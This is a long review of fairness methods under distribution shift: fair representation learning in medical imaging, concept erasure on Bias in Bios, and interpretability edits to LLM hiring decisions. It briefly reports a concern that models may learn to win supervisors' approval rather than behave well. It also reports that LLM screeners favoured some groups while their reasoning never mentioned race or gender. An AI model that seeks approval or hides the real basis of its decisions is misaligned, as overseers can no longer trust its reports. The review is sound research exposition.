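Selection does not change the first factor on the right but can change the second, so the theorem needs the extra condition about label frequencies.

Suppose a blood marker appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. If half the population is ill, someone with the marker has an 80% chance of being ill. If ill people make up 80% of the selected data, the chance in that data is 94%, which is too high for the whole population. In the laboratory example, ill people are more likely to enter the data, so the condition would probably fail without a correction for the disease's true frequency.

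Anthis and Veitch exclude a third source of bias, measurement error. In their example, a model predicts whether people will commit another crime, but the training labels cover only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. If police bias makes reporting and prosecution more likely for one race, the recorded labels differ from the true ones. How well a predictor of recorded crime predicts actual crime depends on how these errors arise, so no simple condition makes the fair predictor optimal.

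Nobody can observe what a model would have predicted for the same person with a different race. Anthis and Veitch therefore also prove that, under their causal assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to an observable criterion in each setting: demographic parity under measurement error, equalised odds under selection on the label, and calibration under selection on predictors.

They tested both results on the Adult data with an invented sensitive attribute assigned to half of the people. To make the attribute affect the input, they changed the recorded race of most of these people. They then created three biased versions of the data and built a fair predictor by averaging an ordinary model's predictions for the two values of the attribute.

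| Source of bias | Ordinary model, biased data | Fair model, biased data | Ordinary model, target | Fair model, target | Model trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

When selection depends on the label, the fair model is 1.6 percentage points less accurate on the biased data but about one point more accurate on the target, where it matches a model trained on the target. Most of this gain doesn't require counterfactual fairness, since an ordinary model trained without the sensitive attribute scored 86.5% on the target.

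Under selection on predictors, fairness and accuracy do not conflict even on the biased data, because the attribute adds no predictive information once U is known. Under measurement error, the fair model is more accurate than the ordinary model on the target population, but much less accurate than a model trained on that population. In each setting, the fair model came within half a percentage point of satisfying the matching group criterion and missed the other two by more than seven points.

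Anthis and Veitch created the attribute, the biases and the target themselves, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real datasets meet the assumptions. They also acknowledge that the counterfactual can be ambiguous, using the example of Bob, a Black defendant whom a court assesses for his risk of reoffending. A White version of Bob might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or in a different one, and the choice between these affects which parts of his record a fair model may use.

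### Recent work on other shifts

A 2025 survey, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, also pairs fairness criteria with kinds of distribution shift. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses causal diagrams to work out which fairness criteria the most accurate predictor satisfies, including when selection affects who is in the data.

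Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, go further and define fairness as stability when the make-up of the population changes. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate of positive predictions is

0.8 − 0.4π

The overall rate of positive predictions is the same for every π only if the two groups have equal rates, which is demographic parity. Equal opportunity, the half of equalised odds that concerns people with a positive label, corresponds to a different family of shifts, in which the mix of groups among those people changes. If equal opportunity holds, the model classifies the same share of them as positive whatever the mix.

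Demographic parity also keeps a quantity constant across a family of populations, but that quantity is the model's rate of positive predictions, and the model's accuracy can still change. If a model gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate but makes more mistakes in one of them, its overall error rate will rise as that group's share of the population grows.

Taturyan and colleagues also trained income models on census data from California and tested them in 11 other states. With two existing fairness methods, the rate of positive predictions fell as the share of White residents rose. Their own method kept the rate closest to a chosen level, though it still varied somewhat. They note that the states do not differ in exactly the way their theory assumes.

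Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, let the overall frequency of the label change as well. If the people within each combination of group and label stay the same, a model that satisfies equalised odds in training also satisfies it in the target, but its accuracy may change. A model that detects 90% of ill patients and clears 70% of healthy ones is right 80% of the time when half the patients are ill, but 74% when a fifth are.

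Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this kind of shift. They trained models on data in which the label was equally common in both groups, then evaluated them on data in which the groups' label rates differed by increasing amounts. One model had similar internal representations for the two groups overall, and its violation of demographic parity rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Another had similar representations across groups for people with the same label, and its violation of equalised odds was 0.05 before the shift and 0.03 after it.

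But Parikh and colleagues also describe a case where equalised odds conflicts with good prediction, because ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease than those in the other. To make the two groups' representations match, a model must represent a severe case in one group like a milder case in the other, which hides a difference that matters for treatment. Makar and D'Amour's diagram rules this out by assuming the signs of disease do not depend on sex. If that assumption fails, equalised odds may still keep the loss constant across their family of distributions, but the most accurate model for the idealised distribution need not satisfy it.

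### What makes a population the right target

The conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears in these theorems because they measure accuracy on a particular target population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that, in experiments, fairness can appear to help or harm accuracy depending on whether researchers first correct the data to match the target population. It also cites Blum and Stangl (2020), who proved that requiring equal opportunity can recover the most accurate classifier for the unbiased population when the training data has certain kinds of bias.

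This is a strong argument for a fairness constraint when the training data are a distorted sample of the people the model will serve. Suppose men and women in a city get pneumonia equally often, but a hospital's archive is missing many healthy women because of how its staff collected the images. The idealised distribution then describes the city better than the archive does, and a developer who cares only about accuracy in the city has good reason to want equalised odds.

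Suppose another hospital is next to a retirement home for former miners, nearly all of them men with damaged lungs. Being male does not cause their pneumonia, so Makar and D'Amour's diagram can still apply and the idealised distribution still belongs to the family. But the hospital will keep treating these men, so a model that uses sex as a predictor may make fewer mistakes on the hospital's actual patients.

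The theorem holds for both hospitals, but it doesn't determine which population either should use as its target. Makar and D'Amour call the motivation it provides for equalised odds "necessarily incomplete". They advise developers to consider how a model affects real decisions, what harm it could do and how it would interact with existing social inequalities. The second hospital might still choose equalised odds on such grounds, for example because it thinks women with pneumonia should not face a higher risk of a missed diagnosis than men. But it could not justify that choice by greater accuracy on the patients it expects to treat.

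## What removing sensitive information costs when deployment resembles training

The hospital next to the miners' retirement home expects its future patients to resemble the ones in its archive. Developers in that position may still want to remove information about sex or race from a model, hoping to make it fairer without making it less accurate. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that when training and test data come from the same population, such a method either has nothing to remove or discards useful information.

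Fair representation learning trains a neural network so that its internal representation of a patient does not reveal a sensitive attribute. In a common version, a second network predicts the patient's sex from the representation, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct.

### Three aims of fairness research

Jones and colleagues distinguish three kinds of research on fairness between groups:

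- **Equal rates across groups.** The aim is to satisfy a criterion such as demographic parity or equalised odds. Researchers introduced fair representation learning for this purpose in 2013. They often achieve equality by making predictions worse for some groups or for all of them, an effect known as levelling down.
- **Best performance for each group on similar data.** Researchers split one collection at random into training and test data, then try to make the model as accurate as possible for every group.
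- **Generalisation to an unbiased population.** The training data contain a correlation that the target lacks, and the model should do well on the target.

The first aim does not rely on a distribution shift. The other two concern accuracy, which must be measured on some population. Jones and colleagues take no position on which aim is right, a judgment they think requires ethical knowledge of the application. They object that researchers use methods designed for the first aim to pursue the other two, often without mentioning the change.

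### Why no representation is both effective and harmless

The paper divides an image into features that the disease causes and features related to the sensitive attribute. It calls a population unbiased if the second kind adds nothing to the first:

P(label | disease features, sensitive features) = P(label | disease features)

A fair representation is *effective* if, in the training population, it contains no information about the sensitive attribute but the representation from standard training would. It is *harmless* if, in the test population, it contains as much information about the label as the whole image does.

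The proof assumes that standard training has enough data to keep everything in the image that helps predict the label, and that it keeps nothing else. Suppose the training and test populations are the same, and a representation is harmless and contains no information about sex.

1. Because the representation is harmless, a developer can calculate each patient's best possible risk score from it alone.
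2. Anything calculated from a representation without information about sex contains no such information either. The best risk scores therefore have the same distribution for men and women.
3. Standard training keeps only the information that these scores require, so its representation doesn't reveal sex either.
4. The fair method had nothing to remove, so it is not effective.

If the training and test populations differ, the third step fails, because standard training learns the best scores for the training population and harmlessness concerns the best scores for the test population.

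(The paper's own proof takes a different route. It assumes that a representation without information about sex must ignore every sex-related feature, which isn't always true. A model can also use such features to cancel out a difference between the sexes, much as one of Makar and D'Amour's networks used sex in reverse. The four steps above don't need that assumption.)

A developer who removes sensitive information to improve accuracy therefore assumes that the bias will be absent or different where the model is evaluated. That assumption may well hold for the hospital whose archive is missing healthy women, but not for the one with the miners.

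### How large the cost can be

Parikh and colleagues cite a simple bound on the loss, which the proof doesn't quantify. If a model satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in how common the label is between them. In the invented pneumonia table from the first section, 62.5% of the men and 37.5% of the women are ill, so the two error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points. To satisfy parity, even a model that could recognise every case would have to miss ill men or flag healthy women. If it flagged half of each sex, it would be wrong about 12.5% of each.

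Parikh and colleagues also measured how removing sensitive information affects performance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To widen the difference in label frequency between groups, they deleted half of the positive examples from the group where the label was rarer, in both the training and test data. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

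| Task | Standard training | Attribute removed overall | Attribute removed among people with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US income) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-rays: fluid in the lungs | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

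Overall removal, which aims at demographic parity, substantially reduced performance on the tabular data. The weaker requirement in the last column, which aims at equalised odds, reduced it by at most 0.03. This requirement still allows the representation to reveal sex to the extent that sex and illness are correlated.

Performance on the X-rays fell only slightly under both requirements, but the removal was incomplete. A separate classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the altered representations somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.98 under standard training. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removing demographic information partly because their methods had not fully removed it.

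### Presentation, prevalence and annotation

Jones and colleagues describe three basic ways in which sensitive features can come to predict a label:

- **Presentation:** the same disease looks different in different groups. If doctors tend to diagnose women later, for example, the disease will look more advanced in their X-rays.
- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same condition differently depending on the group.

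All three count as bias under the paper's definition, but Jones and colleagues write that each may be "fair or unfair" in the real world. A disease may be more common in men because of physiology, for example, or it may only seem so because women had less access to care. Jones and colleagues leave this judgement to experts in the field and assume, for their own analysis, that all three differences are spurious.

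When annotators make systematic mistakes, a model can lose measured accuracy without getting worse. Suppose doctors at a hospital overlook half of the women who have a disease, and the test labels come from the same doctors. A model that learns to overlook these women will agree with the labels more often than one that finds them. Removing information about sex would then be harmful by the paper's definition, which is based on the recorded label, but it might help the patients.

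### The 660 training runs

The experiments used two collections of chest X-rays, two of skin images and one of photographs of the back of the eye. Pairing each collection with its available sensitive attributes (sex, race, age or skin type) gave eleven dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, the researchers kept the original training data and made three biased versions by altering the data for half of the ill people in one group. They reduced the sharpness of these people's images in one version (presentation), deleted the images in another (prevalence) and relabelled them as healthy in the third (annotation). They compared standard training with two fair methods and ran each combination five times, for a total of 11 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 660 runs.

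When the training and test data were both unaltered, the main fair method did about as well as standard training or worse, for both groups in all eleven pairs. It did worst where a person's group was hard to predict from the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of group membership in these images are hard to separate from the signs of disease, so removing the former damages the latter.

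The researchers then trained on the biased versions and tested on unaltered data. The fair method improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the bias concerned presentation and group membership was easy to detect. It gave little or no benefit when the bias concerned prevalence or annotation, and it performed substantially worse for both groups when group membership was hard to detect. The second fair method, which aims for equalised odds, showed the same trends.

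Accuracy can therefore improve only if there is a shift, but a shift falls well short of guaranteeing an improvement. Makar and D'Amour's theorem about prevalence applies to the best model that satisfies equalised odds, and training with a penalty won't necessarily produce that model.

The experiments also depend on Jones and colleagues' assumption that the unaltered datasets are unbiased. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) found that 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in CheXpert, one of the two X-ray datasets, were labeled as having an enlarged heart. All four conditions they studied were also more common in older patients. Jones and colleagues combined all diseases into a single label, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the original CheXpert data probably violate their definition of "unbiased", and some of the losses on the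 unaltered test data may be the kind that the theorem predicts for biased populations.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets usually contain some bias. They note that a proper test would need biased training data and unbiased test data, and that anyone who had unbiased data could train on it instead.

### Losing accuracy on balanced data

The proof assumes plenty of training data. With little data, even removing a feature that adds no information can make a model worse, as Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show with a small example. Two core features determine the label y, and they also determine a spurious feature s:

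y = 2z₁ + 2z₂
s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in some settings.

Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and ignores z₂, which it has never seen vary. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Its prediction is then

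z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The correct weight for z₂ is 2. If α is 1.5, the model with s gives z₂ nearly the correct weight, so removing s increases the error, whereas removing s reduces the error if α is −3. The model with s has lower error whenever α is between 0 and 4.

Removing s can increase the error even when the data is balanced. Khani and Liang prove that if s and y are independent in both training and test data, removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on how the core features vary. This is because balancing controls only the relationship between s and y, but the effect of removing s also depends on parts of the input that the training examples don't cover.

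In one experiment, a small network was trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs to recognise whether someone wore lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings | Accuracy without earrings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
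| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal lowers the average score by one point but raises the worst group's score by nearly 26, so whether it is an improvement again depends on the target.

The same happened with a toxic-comment detector. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a placeholder lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For non-toxic comments, the largest difference in accuracy between any two terms fell from 20.5 points to 1.8. But for comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones, while rising by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

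Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Removing hair colour from a version of the lipstick model that also used earrings lowered accuracy for people wearing only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%.

More data reduces the problem. In a test with handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the lipstick model with earrings to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without earrings on them. This second model reached 83.2% overall and 58.7% for people wearing only earrings, nearly the best result on both measures.

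Jones and colleagues discuss the same exception. They accept that with too little data, standard training may use sensitive information that has no predictive value, and they suggest that removing it might then help. Khani and Liang's results show that removing it can also hurt.

### Medical models at new hospitals

A new hospital may differ from the old one in ways that nobody planned for. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, give a bound for demographic parity:

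gap at the new site ≤ gap at the old site + change in group 0's average prediction + change in group 1's average prediction

If a model flags 30% of both men and women at one hospital, but 35% of men and 25% of women at the next, the gap between the sexes has grown from zero to ten percentage points. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a general hospital that adopts a system from a children's hospital. The system's developers would have to check its fairness again, because adults and children differ in anatomy and disease rates.

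Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness mainly by how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

On the Boston data, several methods reduced these differences with little loss of AUROC, although the fairer models tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. But fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the outside data, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

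In a separate example, a model trained in California missed disease about equally often in men and women there, but on the Boston data its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also found evidence in favour of removal. The models whose representations revealed the least about demographics had smaller average fairness gaps at new sites than the models that had been fairest in Boston. Of the six training methods, the one that removed demographic information with an opposing network had the smallest average gap.

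This doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues, whose proof doesn't apply when the population changes. The two studies also measure different things. A method can narrow a gap by making predictions worse for the better-off group, which Jones and colleagues would count as a failure. Yang and colleagues considered only models with nearly the best overall performance on the Boston data, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out. Their results are a good reason to try removal for a developer who cares about equal error rates and doesn't know where the model will be used. They add that removal would be undesirable where an attribute helps cause the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

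Other studies changed a model's training or final layer instead of removing information from its representation, with mixed results at new hospitals. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (*Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, 2025) trained models to outline the heart in scans of 4,221 White people and 15 Black people. They scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with an expert's. Showing the models the Black participants' scans more often during training cut the gap between the groups from 0.050 to 0.003 on data similar to the training data. At a London hospital, the same change took the gap from 0.007 to 0.012, although with 84 patients neither gap was statistically significant.

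Earlier work had traced much of the bias to parts of the image outside the heart. When Lee and colleagues also cropped out these parts, accuracy at the London hospital rose for both groups, and the gap was 0.008. Cropping removes information that may reveal ethnicity, but it also removes parts of the image that the task doesn't need, which may be why accuracy didn't fall.

Mottez and colleagues had more success by replacing the last layer of an X-ray model with a new classifier and choosing its training examples by how uncertain the model was about them. This reduced differences in performance across sex, age and race groups, both on the original hospital's data and on another hospital's. A simple classifier could predict all three attributes from the kind of representation they used, so these differences can shrink even when the representation contains information about the attributes.

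Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, also leave the representation alone and correct the scores. Their shortcut is a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung. In their training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They adjust the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In terms of odds, the adjustment is

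new odds = old odds × [π* / (1 − π*)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

where π is how common the disease is in the patient's group and π* is the common rate chosen for both. If 75% of patients with drains have a collapsed lung and π* is 50%, a score of 75% (odds of 3 to 1) becomes 50% (even odds).

On test images that went against the training pattern, the correction raised AUROC from 0.23 to 0.73. On images that followed the pattern, it lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73. The correction makes sense for finding untreated patients, because a drain shows that a doctor has already treated the patient. The uncorrected model would probably do better at sorting old X-rays from a hospital where drains and collapsed lungs still go together.

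## Removing gender from language representations used to predict occupation

Researchers have also tried to remove gender from models that predict people's occupations from their biographies. Several of these studies use the Bias in Bios dataset, whose creators objected to gender bias on moral grounds. Some later papers that use the dataset call gender a spurious or unintended signal and score models much as the Waterbirds benchmark does.

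### How error gaps follow an occupation's gender balance

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations ranging in size from professor (118,400 people) to rapper (1,406). They took the occupation label from each biography's first sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and the gender label from its pronouns. They then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

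"Bias in Bios" compared the percentages of women and men in each occupation whom a classifier recognised correctly. The simplest classifier, which only registered which words occurred, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but only 11.6% of the surgeons it recognised. Across occupations, women's share of the occupation correlated with their recognition rate minus men's, at between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier tested.

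Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same, but the correlation was still between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words, such as "husband", also reveal gender. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a classifier still guessed the person's gender correctly from the remaining text 68% of the time.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use the idea of "compounding injustices", from political philosophy, to explain why this matters. On this view, people have a duty not to harm others through actions that are based on past injustices and make them worse. A recruiter who used the classifier to find surgeons would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. If the people the classifier found became the next pool of candidates, the share of women would fall again, as the researchers showed in a ten-round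 simulation.

This argument depends on the gender imbalance in an occupation coming at least partly from injustice, which the paper states as a condition and does not try to prove for each occupation. It doesn't require a population in which half of all surgeons are women. The test biographies come from the same collection as the training ones, and the objection would still apply even if using gender made the classifier more accurate.

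### Hiding gender from every linear classifier

Deleting words left gender recoverable, so other researchers edited the model's internal representation instead. A language model turns a biography into a list of numbers, the vector x. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant (w·x + b). Concept erasure changes x so that such a classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept, such as gender.

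Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, make this precise. A representation "linearly guards" gender if no linear predictor of gender has a lower average loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses. They prove that this is equivalent to

E[x | woman] = E[x | man]

or, in other words, to zero covariance between gender and every number in x.

With a convex loss, replacing each person's score with the average score for their gender can't increase the average loss. If women and men have the same average x, a linear predictor also gives them the same average score, so this replacement gives everyone the same score. Equal averages are therefore enough to ensure that no linear predictor does better than a constant one. If the averages differ, a linear classifier can use the difference to do better.

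Many edits would satisfy this condition, including one that replaces every biography with zeros. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the smallest one. With z for gender and r(x) for the edited vector, it solves

minimise E‖r(x) − x‖² subject to Cov(r(x), z) = 0

and the solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects the rescaled data onto the direction that correlates with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts only the resulting component from the original representation.

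Belrose and colleagues removed gender information from the representations that BERT, an early language model, produced for Bias in Bios. Linear classifiers could no longer detect gender better than chance, while accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

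The paper's stated motive is that popular notions of fairness forbid protected attributes from causally affecting predictions. LEACE instead enforces a linear version of demographic parity, in which every linear score has the same average for women and men. This doesn't guarantee that a classifier will correctly identify female and male surgeons at equal rates.

### An example with nurses and professors

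Suppose a dataset contains 40 female nurses, 10 male nurses, 10 female professors and 40 male professors. The representation has two numbers:

x₁ = 1 for women, −1 for men
x₂ = 1 for nurses, −1 for professors, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1

The average is (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men. Setting x₁ to zero would not hide gender, because x₂ would still be higher for women on average, simply because more of them are nurses. LEACE therefore has to change x₂ as well:

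r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − x₁ × (1, 0.6) = (0, x₂ − 0.6x₁)

The second number now averages zero for both women and men. But the average for female nurses has dropped from 1 to 0.4, and the average for male professors has risen from −1 to −0.4. These two groups, which make up 80% of the data, are now much harder to tell apart. Male nurses (1.6) and female professors (−1.6) have moved further apart.

Here is how accurately the best classifier for the training data predicts occupation from each representation:

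| Information used | Female nurses, male professors | Male nurses, female professors | All, training proportions | All, four equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 95.5% | 62.1% | 88.8% | 78.8% |
| x₂ only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| After LEACE | 65.5% | 94.5% | 71.3% | 80.0% |

On data like the training data, erasing gender lowers accuracy by 17.5 percentage points, far more than ignoring x₁ would. If the four groups are equally common, erasure does slightly better than the original model but worse than using x₂ alone. It also reverses the gap between the sexes, as the classifier now correctly identifies 94.5% of male nurses and 65.5% of female ones.

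Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, and most occupations are less lopsided than these, which may be why LEACE reduced accuracy so little on Bias in Bios.

### A person marks the irrelevant features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used the biographies for a harder test. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so "Is this person a nurse?" and "Is this person a woman?" always had the same answer. They trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, which shows that it had mostly learned to detect gender.

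The researchers then edited the classifier with a method they call SHIFT:

1. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These are usually easier to interpret than single neurons.
2. An approximate calculation estimates how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. In this case, it identified 67 influential features.
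3. A person looks at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, then decides whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
4. The method sets those features to zero. The developers can then retrain the classifier on the original data.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
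|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After trimming | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After trimming and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features a person had marked as related to gender, then retraining the classifier, worked nearly as well as training on balanced data. It did so without any labels that separated gender from profession, because the person who marked the features supplied that distinction. Nothing in the training set establishes that the classifier should predict profession rather than gender, and a developer who wanted a gender detector could have marked the profession features for removal instead.

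Marks and colleagues themselves chose the balanced target, the irrelevant features and the metrics. They acknowledge the role of intention, writing that "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*", not that they predict too poorly. This fits their wider concern that human supervisors who want a model to behave well may instead reward it for winning their approval, and may have no data that separates the two. The balanced set is a good test of whether the edit did what the editor wanted. They don't argue that a recruiter would encounter such a population, or that fairness requires doing well on it.

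Others can omit the intention when they describe the experiment. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, says that removing features that respond to "irrelevant stimuli", such as feminine pronouns, reduces reliance on "spurious correlations". It treats pronouns as irrelevant in themselves, although a pronoun is a useful clue to occupation in most of the original biographies.

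### Keeping the information about occupation

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, try to reduce the damage that erasure does to the main task. Their method, SPLICE, hides gender from linear classifiers as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the representation and the occupation label y unchanged:

Cov(r(x), z) = 0 and Cov(r(x), y) = Cov(x, y)

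The paper proves that SPLICE and LEACE lead to exactly the same predictions if developers refit a linear classifier without penalizing large weights, because both methods remove the same direction. SPLICE can do better if developers penalize large weights or keep the original final layer.

Using the Bias in Bios dataset, Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data. They refitted the classifier with a penalty and tested it on biographies where the two were unrelated. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLICE outperformed LEACE on both average and worst-group accuracy. The researchers say they tested on uncorrelated biographies to measure how much information about occupation remained after gender was removed. They motivate removing gender with the example of software that screens CVs, but don't argue for a particular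 standard of fairness in hiring.

In another experiment, the researchers wanted language models to ignore stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts about word meaning (waitresses are women). In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE and LEACE both greatly reduced the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". LEACE also weakened the influence of factual gender, while SPLICE strengthened it. The researchers had to decide which associations with gender to keep before they could judge either result.

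He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a better eraser cannot remove the underlying conflict. In the nurse example, suppose a score averages 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, regardless of gender. Since 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, the difference between women's and men's average scores is

(0.8 − 0.2) × (1 − (−1)) = 1.2

Hiding gender from linear classifiers requires the average representation to be the same for women and men. Because gender and occupation are correlated, a linear score can then remain informative about occupation only if its average differs between women and men in the same occupation. The same holds for any task that is correlated with the attribute being removed.

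He and colleagues propose instead to equalise the averages for the two groups only among people with the same task label. Their method, TC-LEACE, would leave x₂ intact in the example and keep the accuracy at 84.1%. It enforces a linear version of equalised odds, whereas LEACE enforces a linear version of demographic parity.

They chose this aim to protect privacy. In their main case, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube. Of the patients with a tube, 88% had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so the diagnosis reveals a good deal about who has had one. The researchers accept that much disclosure because recipients have permission to learn the diagnosis, but they try to prevent any more. On these X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear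 classifier lost with LEACE. The paper states its aim clearly and justifies it by the principle that recipients should be able to infer no more than their task requires, but an employer choosing between the two methods would need a different justification.

### Race and gender directions in hiring models

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied a related edit to language models used to decide whom to interview. They gave the models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. With simple instructions not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning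 never mentioned race or gender.

The edit finds the direction u that separates a model's average internal activity for two groups, such as Black and White people. It then moves each activity vector v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The researchers did this for race and gender, at every layer and every word. The gaps always shrank to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

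Karvonen and Marks aim for equal interview rates for résumés that differ only in what they suggest about race or gender. They take this standard from a long tradition of experiments on employer discrimination, and their instructions to the models cite discrimination law. They don't imagine a population where race and qualifications are unrelated, and don't need to, because they compare versions of the same résumé. Few people would dispute the standard for résumés that are otherwise identical.

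They again counted differences in interview rates as bias in their test with colleges, but this is more debatable. They added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges of broadly similar standing, but acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. An employer might consider some of this relevant.

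### Questions where equal treatment is wrong

Making a model ignore group membership can also lead to wrong answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They built eight new benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the correct answer distinguishes between groups and 1,000 where it doesn't. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, which American law allows.

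Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models worse at recognising real differences. For instance, a model would correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it would say that neither sex was. Wang and colleagues did not test erasure, so it is unclear whether LEACE or a similar edit would cause the same mistakes.

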